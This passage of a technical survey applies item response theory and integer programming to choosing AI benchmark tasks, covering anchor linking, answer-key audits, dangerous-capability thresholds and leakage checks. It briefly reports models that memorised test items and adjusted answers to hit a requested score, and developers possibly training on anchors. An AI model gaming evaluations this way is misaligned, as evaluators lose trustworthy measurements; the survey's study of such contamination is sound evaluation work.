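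The table gives results for ten tasks, using logs of 99 runs that each covered the same 715 tasks. Prediction is the R² on runs that the selection did not use, and coverage is 1 if the selected tasks span the whole taxonomy.

| Method | Prediction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy only | 0.689 | 0.649 |
| Greedy, ties broken by variety (tolerance 0.05) | 0.731 | 0.815 |
| Greedy, ties broken at random (tolerance 0.05) | 0.626 | 0.588 |
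| Random tasks | 0.567 | 0.490 |
| Variety only | 0.490 | 0.820 |

Breaking ties by variety improved both measures. Vasilescu and colleagues explain that greedy selection chooses tasks based on tiny differences in fit that are mostly noise, so ignoring those differences does little harm. The R² values are probably too high, because the 99 runs include only 46 distinct versions of the agent, and repeated runs of one version could end up on both sides of the split.

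A preference for variety is weaker than a quota. A team about to release new charting features would want at least two charting tasks in the test, and a tie-breaker doesn't guarantee any. Fixed minimums would solve this, and the greedy rule could still choose the remaining tasks. The missing cost data matter less for a test this short, since ten tasks at the average price cost about $10.

### A fixed budget in dollars

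Unlike these designs, *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) limits total spending directly. It is for developers who want to compare two versions of a coding agent with one run per task. The method starts with a benchmark of 113 tasks with four published runs per agent. For each task, it draws one run per agent at random, correlates the results with the agents' full scores, and repeats this 10,000 times. The task's reliability is the correlation that 95 percent of the draws exceed. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a reliability of at least 0.50.

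The program then goes down the list, starting with the most reliable task, and takes every task that still fits the budget. In one example, the top seven tasks fit and left 5.6 cents. The next 17 each cost more than that, so the eighth task selected was ranked 25th.

Price does not affect the ranking, unlike in cost-aware greedy selection, so an expensive task near the top can use up money that would have paid for two tasks that are each almost as reliable. An integer program with one cost constraint could check for such swaps, although adding up reliabilities would not account for overlap between similar tasks.

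Conn used the method to revise an agent's instructions over 13 evaluations, for $27.86 in total. The final version cost 58 percent less to run than the first, a clear difference (p = 0.008). Its score rose from 36.5 to 42.4 percent, but a gain of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.33).

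## Whether a set chosen on older models works on newer ones

Evaluators use the results of earlier models to choose questions and tasks, then give them to models that did not exist at the time. Most tests of these methods hold out some models at random, so the held-out models are about as strong as the ones used to make the selection, while a new release is often stronger than all of them.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from 50 questions. It used 19 benchmarks, with results from 83 to 448 models on each. One split treated a random 75 percent of the models as the earlier models and the rest as new. The other treated the weakest half as earlier and the strongest 30 percent as new. The table gives the average error in percentage points for eight of the methods.

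| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Questions and regression optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
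| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On similar models, a regression on random questions did better than Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, and its error on a typical benchmark was 37 percent lower than that of the plain average. On stronger models, the same method tripled the error. Only the corrected average still beat the plain average of random questions, on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

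### Why a regression helped more than careful selection

The regression predicts a model's full score from its answers to the 50 questions, with weights fitted to the earlier models. Suppose the 50 questions are easier than the benchmark as a whole, and the earlier models average 70 percent on them but 60 percent on the full benchmark. A plain average would overestimate a similar new model's full score by about 10 points, and the regression removes that error. It also gives more weight to questions where correct answers correlate with a high full score.

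Selecting a representative set adds little because the regression later corrects for an unrepresentative one. Searching through 10,000 random sets lowered the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that a plain average of twice as many random questions beats every method, even on similar models. Their averages support this only for stronger models, where the error is 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 with the corrected average on 50. For similar models, the error is 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.7 with the best method on 50.

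### Why the regression failed on stronger models

A regression pulls its predictions toward the average of the models it was fitted on, because some of the differences between their scores on 50 questions are due to chance. Suppose the earlier models average 40 percent, and the prediction rises by 0.6 points for every point a model scores above that average on the sample. The regression will then predict 64 percent for a new model that scores 80 percent on both the sample and the full benchmark.

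The regression also gives a weight of zero to any question that every earlier model failed, because there are no data on how success on it relates to the full score. Solving such a question therefore doesn't raise a new model's estimated score, even though the model may have improved most on these questions.

Adding questions reduces these errors but does not remove them. With 200 questions instead of 50, the regression's error on stronger models fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the error of the plain average fell from 4.6 to 2.0. On the image benchmark ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to models with less than 80 percent accuracy. It worked well for new models in that range but less well for more accurate ones.

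tinyBenchmarks held up better, probably because an item response model has no built-in upper limit on ability. A model that answers nearly everything correctly gets a high ability estimate, which predicts success on most of the other questions too. But the method was still slightly worse than a plain average of random questions.

The corrected average, which statisticians call augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses predictions only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. It fits a regression to the new model's 50 answers, predicting each one from the earlier models' results on the same question. The estimate for a benchmark of N questions is

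s + (1 − n/N)(p_rest − p_sample),

where s is the new model's score on the n sampled questions, and p_rest and p_sample are its average predicted scores on the other questions and on the sample. Suppose the model gets 60 percent of 50 questions right, and the predictions average 58 percent for the sample and 53 percent for the remaining 4,950. The sample was apparently easy, so the estimate is about 55 percent. If all the predictions were 10 points too low, the subtraction would cancel the error. If they carried no information, the two averages would be about equal, which leaves the plain score.

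Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the earlier ones. They calculated similarity as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. For most methods, errors were larger for less similar models. A large difference in accuracy is enough to make two models dissimilar by this measure. If one model gets 50 percent of the questions right and another gets 90 percent right, including every question the first got right, they agree on 60 percent. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so their similarity is 0.2.

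The gap between the weakest half and the strongest 30 percent makes this a severe test. *BayesAME* (2026) uses a similar test, treating the ten best models as new and leaving out the next 20 percent. Maia Polo and colleagues instead tested tinyBenchmarks on models from later dates and reported that its estimates were fairly robust. Their test covered three months for MMLU and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and six for the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. The two results are compatible because many later entries on a public leaderboard are variants of existing models. Evaluators can probably rely on the old selection when testing another variant, but they should at least add a random sample when testing a model well above the old range.

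### Information at abilities above the old range

Item information shows how quickly a fixed set can lose precision. The table shows this for one item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, and for a test of 40 such items, as the model's ability increases.

| Ability θ | Chance of success | Item information | Standard error with 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5625 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.336 | 0.27 |
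| 2 | 0.953 | 0.102 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.024 | 1.01 |

One of these items provides as much information at θ = 0 as 23 of them do at θ = 3. A model at θ = 3 answers all 40 correctly 64 percent of the time, and a model at θ = 4 does so 91 percent of the time. Both will therefore often get a perfect score, although their θ values differ by one unit.

Adaptive tests such as that of Hofmann and colleagues postpone this problem, but only while the bank has harder questions with known parameters. Older models are of little use for calibrating those questions. In the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between an AI model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b, so an answer gives as much information about b as about θ. A model at θ = 0 provides 0.024 units of information about the difficulty of a question with a = 1.5 and b = 3, and would answer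 it correctly about once in 90 attempts. If 50 such models try the question, probably none will answer it correctly, and its difficulty could then be 3, 5 or 10.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) ran 24 models on ProofGrid, their benchmark of 15 tasks in which models write, check or repair logical proofs, and measured how informative it is at different ability levels. One ProofGrid problem, with discrimination a = 1.53 and difficulty b = 1.19, gives information of 0.58 at θ = 1.2, roughly the ability of Gemini 3, but less than 0.08 at θ = −1, near the ability of Grok-3.

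To summarize a whole task, they average its information over a band of abilities. They then divide this by the most that items with the same discriminations could provide in that band, which they would reach if all their difficulties were at its midpoint. For a single item, the average information between θ_1 and θ_2 is

a(P(θ_2) − P(θ_1)) / (θ_2 − θ_1).

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the average information is 0.476 between −1 and 1 and 0.034 between 2 and 4. A task of such items would score 1 in the lower band and 0.07 in the upper one. The score measures only how well the difficulties fit the band, so a task with weakly discriminating items can also score 1. An evaluator should also look at the information itself.

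Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that most ProofGrid tasks separate mid-tier models best. Several also separate the top models well, but none are very good at separating much weaker ones. If models keep improving, this is better for a benchmark than separating weak models well and strong ones poorly, although estimates from only 24 models are uncertain.

They also argue that a benchmark becomes obsolete when most models score above 90 percent, rather than when the top two or three reach 95 percent, just as a school exam remains useful if a few students get everything right. That is reasonable for comparing all the models on the market. But for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the current leader, the benchmark is no longer useful once the top few models reach the ceiling.

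### Anchor items and linked scales

Testing agencies regularly replace items, so they need a way to keep scores comparable. Calibration usually sets zero on the ability scale to the average ability of the calibration sample. If an evaluator calibrates new questions on newer, stronger models, zero will correspond to a higher ability than before.

The standard solution is to include some old items, called anchor items, among the new ones. (The Anchor Points method uses "anchor" in a different sense.) The change in the anchor items' estimated difficulties shows how far the scale has moved. Here is an invented example under the Rasch model.

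| Item | Difficulty from older models | Difficulty from newer models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Anchor 4 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| New item | – | 0.8 | – |

The new difficulty estimates for the first three anchors are on average 1.5 lower than the old ones, so adding 1.5 to the new estimates puts them on the old scale. The new item then has a difficulty of 2.3. Under the two-parameter model, the unit of the scale can change too, so the evaluator also has to rescale the new estimates using the spread of the anchors' difficulties.

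Anchor 4 has become much easier than the others, perhaps because developers trained on it. If the evaluator kept it, the average difference would be 1.9, and all the newer models would appear about 0.4 units more able than they are. One leaked anchor among several stands out in this way. If all the anchors have leaked, the differences may look consistent and the evaluator could mistake memorization for progress, so some anchors should stay private.

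Anchors also have to be informative for both groups of models. If the older models are near θ = 0 and the newer ones near θ = 3, anchors with difficulties near 0 are too easy for the newer models, and anchors near 3 are too hard for the older ones. Models of intermediate ability can link the two groups. A model at θ = 1.5 gives 0.19 units of information about an item with a = 1.5 and a difficulty of either 0 or 3, about eight times as much as a model whose ability is 3 units from the item's difficulty. An evaluator who renews part of the bank with every generation of models will already have tested intermediate models, while one who waits for the old set to fail may have to go back and run them.

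AI evaluators have one advantage over testing agencies here, because a model can answer every item in a bank and people rarely have time to. Li and colleagues split large benchmarks into parts and calibrated each part separately. They used the same models for every part, so they didn't need anchor items to connect the parts. An evaluator can also run old models on new questions, as long as providers still offer those models.

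*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) adds new items as part of the evaluation. It calibrates a fixed set of anchor items for each category under the Rasch model. If a new model falls outside the range of the reference models, the method generates items near that model's limit and places them on the existing scale, so nobody has to write questions in advance for every future model. However, the link between the new items and the scale is likely to be weakest for models far above the reference range, because nearly all the reference models will fail those items.

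### Fixed-parameter calibration in a growing suite

Instead of calibrating new items separately and then shifting the scale, an agency can hold the anchors' parameters at their old values while it estimates the rest. The new items then end up on the old scale directly. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied this method, known as fixed-parameter calibration, to suites that gain new datasets over time:

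1. Fit an item response model with several abilities to the reference models' answers on the first dataset.
2. Group its questions by their estimated parameters, and keep the most central question of each group as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its parameters with all earlier anchors held fixed, then choose anchors from it in the same way.
4. To evaluate a new model, run it on the anchors, estimate its abilities and predict its scores on the full datasets.

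The alternative is to re-estimate everything whenever a dataset arrives, which costs more each time and shifts the scale.

Habba and colleagues tested the method with 395 models on the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard and with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, predicted scores were off by two to three points. The error stayed stable as they added datasets, so holding old parameters fixed did not make it build up. The table gives the rank correlation with the full evaluation.

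| Suite and anchors per dataset | Random questions | Re-estimating everything | Fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Leaderboard, 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leaderboard, 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU, 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU, 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The main result is that fixed parameters did practically as well as re-estimating everything. The advantage over random questions is limited to small numbers of anchors, and on MMLU it is gone at 25 per subject. Choosing the most discriminating questions as anchors produced much larger errors than choosing central ones. The method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable on the leaderboard, but 25 were enough on MMLU.

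The experiment does not settle whether the method works on stronger models. Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, but in practice later datasets tend to be harder because developers write them for stronger models. Holding parameters fixed also preserves any errors in them. If data from weak models produced a poor estimate of a hard anchor's difficulty, the error affects every later ability estimate that uses that anchor. A sensible compromise would be to keep the parameters fixed for routine evaluations and recalibrate occasionally, using the anchors to link the new scale to the old one. Ling and colleagues similarly recommend testing shortened benchmarks on newly released models and refreshing them when they stop separating models well.

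### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

An evaluator who needs harder items might look in the existing bank for questions that few models answer correctly, but some of those questions have wrong answer keys. Suppose a bank has 20 very hard questions and 50 with wrong keys, and the earlier models rarely match the key on any of them. Most of the questions that look suitable for a stronger model would then be faulty.

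Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of stronger models to tell the two kinds apart. As ability rises, models become more likely to match a correct key and less likely to match a wrong one. Land and Bikel use a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit d to the three-parameter model:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

They fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. At very high ability, success becomes certain in the first version and impossible in the second. They flag the question if the version with d = 0 fits the answers better.

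They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong answer keys. Among all 874 flagged questions, 81 percent had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. These figures may be somewhat too high because the check was not fully independent of the method. The method flags questions on which strong models disagree with the key, and an AI model then decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. For a simpler method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, the figure for the top 200 was 91.5 percent.

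Land and Bikel trace the errors to three main causes. Some benchmarks assign labels by a mechanical rule, such as marking a response correct because it meets a formatting requirement. Others contain mistakes carried over from the datasets they were built on. Other faulty questions have duplicate options or depend on a convention, so no single answer is best. The audit also found that one reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training, matched the wrong answer keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark data or on material derived from it.

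Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of MMLU's keys are wrong. If so, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5 percent, and one with a higher score must have matched some of the wrong keys. An audit based on weak models would miss many of these errors, since weak models fail both hard questions and faulty ones. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the audit when stronger models become available.

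### What fitted difficulty reflects

Renewing a bank would take much less effort if evaluators could predict a question's difficulty from its text. Paquin and Jain tested whether this is possible on all 14,042 MMLU questions, with difficulties estimated from 1,000 open-weight models. They described each question by nine features of its text, including reasoning-chain length, grammatical complexity, word rarity and the number of named entities.

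| Predictors | Share of the variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Word count | 0.6% |
| Nine text features | 3.3% |
| Language-model representation of the question and options | 12.7% |
| Subject | 13.5% |
| Language-model representation and subject | 16.0% |

These shares are for questions not used to fit the regression. A question's subject, one of 57, predicts its difficulty better than all nine text features do, and even the best combination leaves about 84 percent of the variation unexplained. Much of that 84 percent presumably depends on whether models have learned the particular fact a question asks for.

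Random error in the difficulties can't explain the weak predictions. When Paquin and Jain calibrated the questions on two separate groups of 500 models, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. But both groups came from the same leaderboard, and the 1,000 models cover only 50 combinations of model family and size. Like the random split in Zhang and colleagues' study, this comparison used similar models. It shows that the difficulties are stable for models of this kind, but not that the same questions will be hard for a new generation.

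Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures the recall of facts and that its single score mixes separate abilities. The evidence for separate abilities is modest. Ability in STEM subjects correlates at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects, so one number describes most models well. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 22 percent are not in the top 50 for STEM. But the figure was similar, 22.4 percent, when Paquin and Jain grouped whole subjects at random, so it is not evidence of a special divide between STEM and the other subjects.

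Difficulty is hard to predict, so neither a question's writer nor a text-based formula can supply reliable values of b for the integer program that assembles the test. The writer can aim for harder questions, but the evaluator has to run them on models first, including some strong enough to answer them.

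## An AI evaluation suite written as an integer program

Once an evaluator has calibrated a bank of tasks, almost every rule for a human test has a direct counterpart in AI evaluation. In the table, x_i is again 1 if task i is in the suite and 0 otherwise.

| Human test | AI suite | Linear form |
|---|---|---|
| Content quota | Minimum number of tasks per risk domain | the x's of the domain's tasks add up to at least L |
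| Testing time | Cost in dollars, tokens or hours | c_1x_1 + … + c_Nx_N ≤ C |
| Mutually exclusive items | Near-duplicate tasks | x_i + x_j ≤ 1 |
| Questions on one passage | Tasks that share an environment | l_s v_s ≤ the sum of the x's of the tasks in environment s ≤ u_s v_s |
| Exposure limit | Protection from leakage | x_i = 0 once task i has reached its limit |
| Parallel forms | Public and held-back versions | x_i,public + x_i,held ≤ 1, with the same z for both versions |
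| Cutoff | Capability threshold θ_k | I_1(θ_k)x_1 + … + I_N(θ_k)x_N ≥ r_k z |

Cost is the least exact of these translations because it depends heavily on the model, and each c_i is a forecast for a model that nobody has run yet. The average cost for earlier models is a natural forecast, but an evaluator who can't exceed the budget should use the costs of the most expensive comparable model.

If an environment, such as a simulated company network, costs f_s to set up, the evaluator can add f_s v_s to the left-hand side of the budget constraint. This term counts the setup cost once, however many tasks use the environment. The solver will then tend to choose several tasks from the same environment.

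Developers usually describe a capability threshold in words, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a bioweapon, but the integer program requires a number, θ_k. An evaluator can estimate it by asking experts which tasks a model at the threshold would solve half the time. The difficulties of those tasks give the threshold's position on the ability scale. If they spread over a whole unit of the scale, the evaluator can require the suite to provide information across that range instead of at a single point.

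### Six tasks and two thresholds

This example uses an invented bank of six tasks in three domains: cyberattacks, biology and autonomy (long tasks that a model carries out without supervision). The evaluator wants to know whether a new model has reached a lower threshold, which calls for closer testing, or an upper one, which calls for extra safeguards.

| Task | Information at the lower threshold | Information at the upper threshold | Cost | Total information | Total per unit of cost |
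|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyber 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 2. Cyber 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 3. Biology 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 4. Biology 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 5. Autonomy 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 6. Autonomy 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The budget is 8, each domain needs at least one task, and the two cyber tasks are near-duplicates, so the suite may include only one of them. Both thresholds matter equally. The maximin model, which makes the lowest information as high as possible, is then:

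maximize z

subject to 0.9x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.3x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_5 + 0.3x_6 ≥ z (lower threshold),

0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.4x_4 + 0.9x_5 + 0.4x_6 ≥ z (upper threshold),

4x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + x_4 + 5x_5 + 2x_6 ≤ 8 (budget),

x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1, x_3 + x_4 ≥ 1 and x_5 + x_6 ≥ 1 (domains),

x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 (near-duplicates),

with z at least 0 and every x_i equal to 0 or 1.

Only five of the 64 possible selections obey all the rules.

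| Suite | Cost | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Lowest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 2, biology 1, biology 2, autonomy 2 | 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cyber 2, biology 2, autonomy 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Cyber 2, biology 1, autonomy 2 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cyber 2, biology 2, autonomy 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cyber 1, biology 2, autonomy 2 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best suite consists of cyber 2, both biology tasks and autonomy 2. The relaxation, which allows fractions of tasks, confirms this without a list of every possible suite. The suite needs exactly one cyber task, which uses at least 2 units of budget and adds at most 0.3 to the information at the upper threshold. The remaining 6 units add the most information there if they go to biology 2, biology 1 and autonomy 2, in that order. Those three tasks use exactly 6 units and add 1.5, so no suite can exceed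 1.8 at the upper threshold, even with fractions of tasks.

Information of 1.8 gives a standard error of 0.75, which is too large to distinguish two thresholds one unit apart. A useful suite would need many more tasks, but the integer program would have the same form.

### Greedy selection from the same bank

A greedy rule that picks the task with the most total information, and breaks ties in favour of the first one listed, starts with cyber 1, which leaves a budget of 4. Cyber 2 is then ruled out because it is a near-duplicate, and autonomy 1 because it exceeds the remaining budget. The rule adds biology 1 and then biology 2, which uses up the budget, so the suite has no autonomy task. The suite's lowest information is 1.3.

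The result depends on the order of the list. If the rule had started with cyber 2 or autonomy 1, which have the same total information as cyber 1, it would have ended with cyber 2, biology 2 and autonomy 1, a valid suite worth 1.5.

An evaluator could also require the rule to check, before each pick, that the budget left afterward would cover the domains still missing. After cyber 1, this check rules out biology 1, because picking it would leave one unit, too little for an autonomy task. The rule then selects cyber 1, biology 2 and autonomy 2. This suite is valid, but at 1.0 it is the worst of the five.

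Dividing the total information by cost works much better here. The rule picks biology 2, cyber 2, autonomy 2 and biology 1, which is the best suite. It does less well at some other budgets.

| Budget | Best lowest information | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 to 11 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 13 or 14 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 15 or more | 2.2 | 2.1 |

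At a budget of 7, the greedy rule uses 5 on its first three picks, which leaves too little for biology 1. Choosing biology 1 instead of biology 2 would have used the whole budget and raised the lowest information from 1.1 to 1.4.

The table can also help an evaluator set the budget. Raising the budget from 7 to 8 adds 0.4 to the lowest information, while raising it further to 11 adds nothing. Once the evaluator has written the program, solving it again for each budget takes little effort.

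### A budget of 4

The cheapest suite with a task from every domain costs 5, so the program has no solution at a budget of 4. Removing the budget limit or any one of the three domain minimums makes a suite possible.

The weighted deviations model returns a suite anyway, because it penalizes unmet requirements instead of forbidding them. Suppose each missing domain costs 10 penalty points, each unit over budget costs 5, and each unit of information below a target of 1.2 at either threshold costs 1. These are the four best suites:

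| Suite | Cost | Requirements missed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 2, biology 2, autonomy 2 | 5 | Budget by 1, information by 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Cyber 2, biology 2 | 3 | Autonomy, information by 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Cyber 2, autonomy 2 | 4 | Biology, information by 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Biology 2, autonomy 2 | 3 | Cyber, information by 0.8 | 10.8 |

With these weights, the solution exceeds the budget by 1. If the evaluator has no more money, the budget has to stay a hard constraint, and the solution leaves out autonomy. Doubling the penalty for a missing autonomy task would result in a solution that leaves out biology instead.

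The last three suites differ by at most 0.3 points, so which danger goes untested depends on small differences in information, which are a poor basis for that choice. An evaluator should first run the program with fixed requirements, find that no suite meets them, and then either raise the budget or deliberately choose which domain to omit and report it as untested.

### One ability across domains

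The program adds up information from cyber, biology and autonomy tasks as if they all measured the same ability. If they do, the domain minimums add nothing to precision, as Adema and colleagues observed of content quotas in general. If each domain's tasks measure a separate ability, one task per domain is far too few to measure it precisely.

In the best suite, autonomy 2 is the only autonomy task, and it provides information of 0.3 at the lower threshold. If the cyber and biology tasks provide no information about autonomy, the standard error of the autonomy estimate at that threshold is 1.8, rather than the 0.73 implied by the suite's total information of 1.9.

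The assumption is more plausible for capabilities than for safe behaviour. Krumdick and colleagues found that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' results across many tasks, so a model that is good at cyber tasks is probably good at biology too. But the exceptions matter most in a test of dangerous capabilities. If a developer removes biology texts from a model's training data, the model may be much worse at biology than one would expect from its cyber results, and a suite that relies on those results would overestimate the danger. The same suite would underestimate the danger of a model with extra training in biology.

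Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for 134 models on each of eight benchmarks of safe behaviour. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in these abilities, and three explained 77 percent. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

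Item information can't reveal such a conflict, because its formula squares the discrimination. If an evaluator fitted one ability to HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard together, many OR-Bench-Hard prompts would probably get negative discriminations but positive information. The program could select these prompts as good measures of safety, even though answering them helpfully would lower a model's estimated safety.

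An item response model may need more than one ability to describe results on even a single benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted several item response models to the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench prompts. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well each statistical model predicted them. The last column converts their measure, log-loss, into the geometric mean of the probabilities that a statistical model gave to the hidden results.

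| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two parameters per prompt | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with guessing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities (direct, contextual and copyright requests) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities (one per harm category) | 0.255 | 77% |

Most of the gap between the first row and the third disappears when the one-ability model also allows for guessing, so comparing only those two rows would exaggerate the case for several abilities. The remaining difference still favours three abilities. The number of abilities also matters when comparing developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on their overall tendency to refuse, models from different developers still behaved differently on a handful of prompts, but these differences largely disappeared when the models were matched on their tendency to refuse that specific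 kind of request. A suite with many copyright prompts could therefore favour one developer over another even if their models had the same overall tendency to refuse.

When a single ability score is not enough, the simplest solution is to build a separate test for each ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 prompts. On models that they had not used for calibration, the rank correlations with the full estimates were 0.94 for refusal strictness (0.90 with random prompts), 0.83 for truthfulness (0.67) and 0.89 for contextual harm (0.87). Most of the gain was in truthfulness. When they used the same number of prompts in a single test covering all the benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

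An evaluator who wants a single program can replace the two information constraints with six, one for each combination of domain and threshold. In the six-task bank, the best possible value of z is then 0.3 at any budget, because the suite may include only one of the two cyber tasks and neither gives more than 0.3 at the upper threshold. A standard error of 0.5 requires information of 4, about thirteen times as much. The evaluator would need to write more tasks, because no selection method can make up the difference. If the abilities differ but are correlated, van der Linden's model for several traits can use some of the information that the domains share.

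### Tasks that share an environment or a scaffold

Adding up information also assumes local independence, which tasks in the same environment can violate. If a model can't work out how to log in to a simulated laboratory database, it fails every task that needs the database, and the second failure adds almost no information beyond the first.

A common approximation divides the summed information of m similar tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their results among models of equal ability. If the two biology tasks share an environment and ρ is 0.5, their joint information falls from 0.8 to 0.53 at the lower threshold and from 1.1 to 0.73 at the upper. The previously best suite then gives only 1.43 at the upper threshold. The better choice is now cyber 2, biology 2 and autonomy 1, which together give at least 1.5 at both thresholds.

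The program can take this into account with a variable w that is at least 0 and at least x_3 + x_4 − 1, so that w is 1 when both biology tasks are in the suite. The evaluator then subtracts 0.27w from the information at the lower threshold and 0.37w from the information at the upper threshold. These subtractions require an estimate of ρ, which is rough when there are few earlier models. With 20 models, its standard error is about 0.2.

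The evaluator can cap the number of tasks per environment without such an estimate, using the same constraint that limits questions on one passage. Alternatively, the evaluator can treat all the tasks in an environment as one item, score it by how many of them the model solves, and calibrate it as a whole. Restarting the environment between tasks prevents a crash in one from affecting the next, but it doesn't help a model that can't work out how to log in.

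*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a simulation study of evaluations for physical AI, acknowledges that real data may violate both the one-ability and independence assumptions. It cites evidence that item response models tolerate moderate violations, but its simulated data satisfy both assumptions, so they can't test that tolerance. Even if an ability estimate remains usable, its standard error may be wrong, and the program selects tasks by the information that determines that standard error.

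The scaffold, the software around the model, is usually the same for every task in the suite. If it helps or hinders all tasks about equally, it doesn't make their results depend on one another, and the ability estimate describes the model and scaffold together. But if the scaffold's web browser is unreliable, the tasks that need it will tend to fail together, and the evaluator should treat them like tasks that share an environment.

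A new scaffold can also change the difficulty of some tasks more than others, which makes the old calibration unreliable. Ling and colleagues recommend that full and shortened evaluations use the same judges, prompts, decoding settings and agent harnesses. An evaluator who must change the scaffold should first rerun some earlier models with the new scaffold and re-estimate the task parameters.

### Leakage and held-back forms

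Exposure limits and parallel forms protect exam questions from test-takers who pass them on. An AI task leaks differently, when the task or a solution to it reaches the people or data that shape a later model. One run may be enough if the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer keeps the logs. An exposure limit for AI tasks should therefore count the developers that have seen a task and the test rounds that have used it, rather than the share of models tested on it.

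*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found evidence of leakage from public tests by examining 21 language models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. There were signs that the models had memorized the items and could adjust their answers to reach a requested score. The models also identified the trait each item measures, with an average F1 score of 0.94 (1 is perfect). This is weaker evidence of memorization, because someone who has never seen the questionnaire can guess that a statement about being talkative measures extraversion.

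Rewording the items is a common response. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) warns that reworded or newly generated items may not capture the intended trait, and that researchers rarely check whether they do. In a calibrated bank, the old difficulty and discrimination estimates may also no longer hold for reworded items.

Another response is to keep tasks secret. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes disclosing them only when the test is given and later releasing a random subset, so others can check its quality and whether models had seen it before. It also warns that information can leak between models tested at different times, especially if they come from the same developer. Once a developer's model has been tested on a held-back form, that form is no longer fully secret for the developer's next model.

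An integer program can assemble the public and held-back versions of a suite as parallel forms, with each task in at most one of them. Because the forms measure equally well on the same scale, a model that trained on the public tasks should get a higher ability estimate on the public form. If each form has information of 16, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.35, so a gap of more than two standard errors, or 0.7, would be suspicious. If each form had information of only 1.8, the gap would have to exceed 2.

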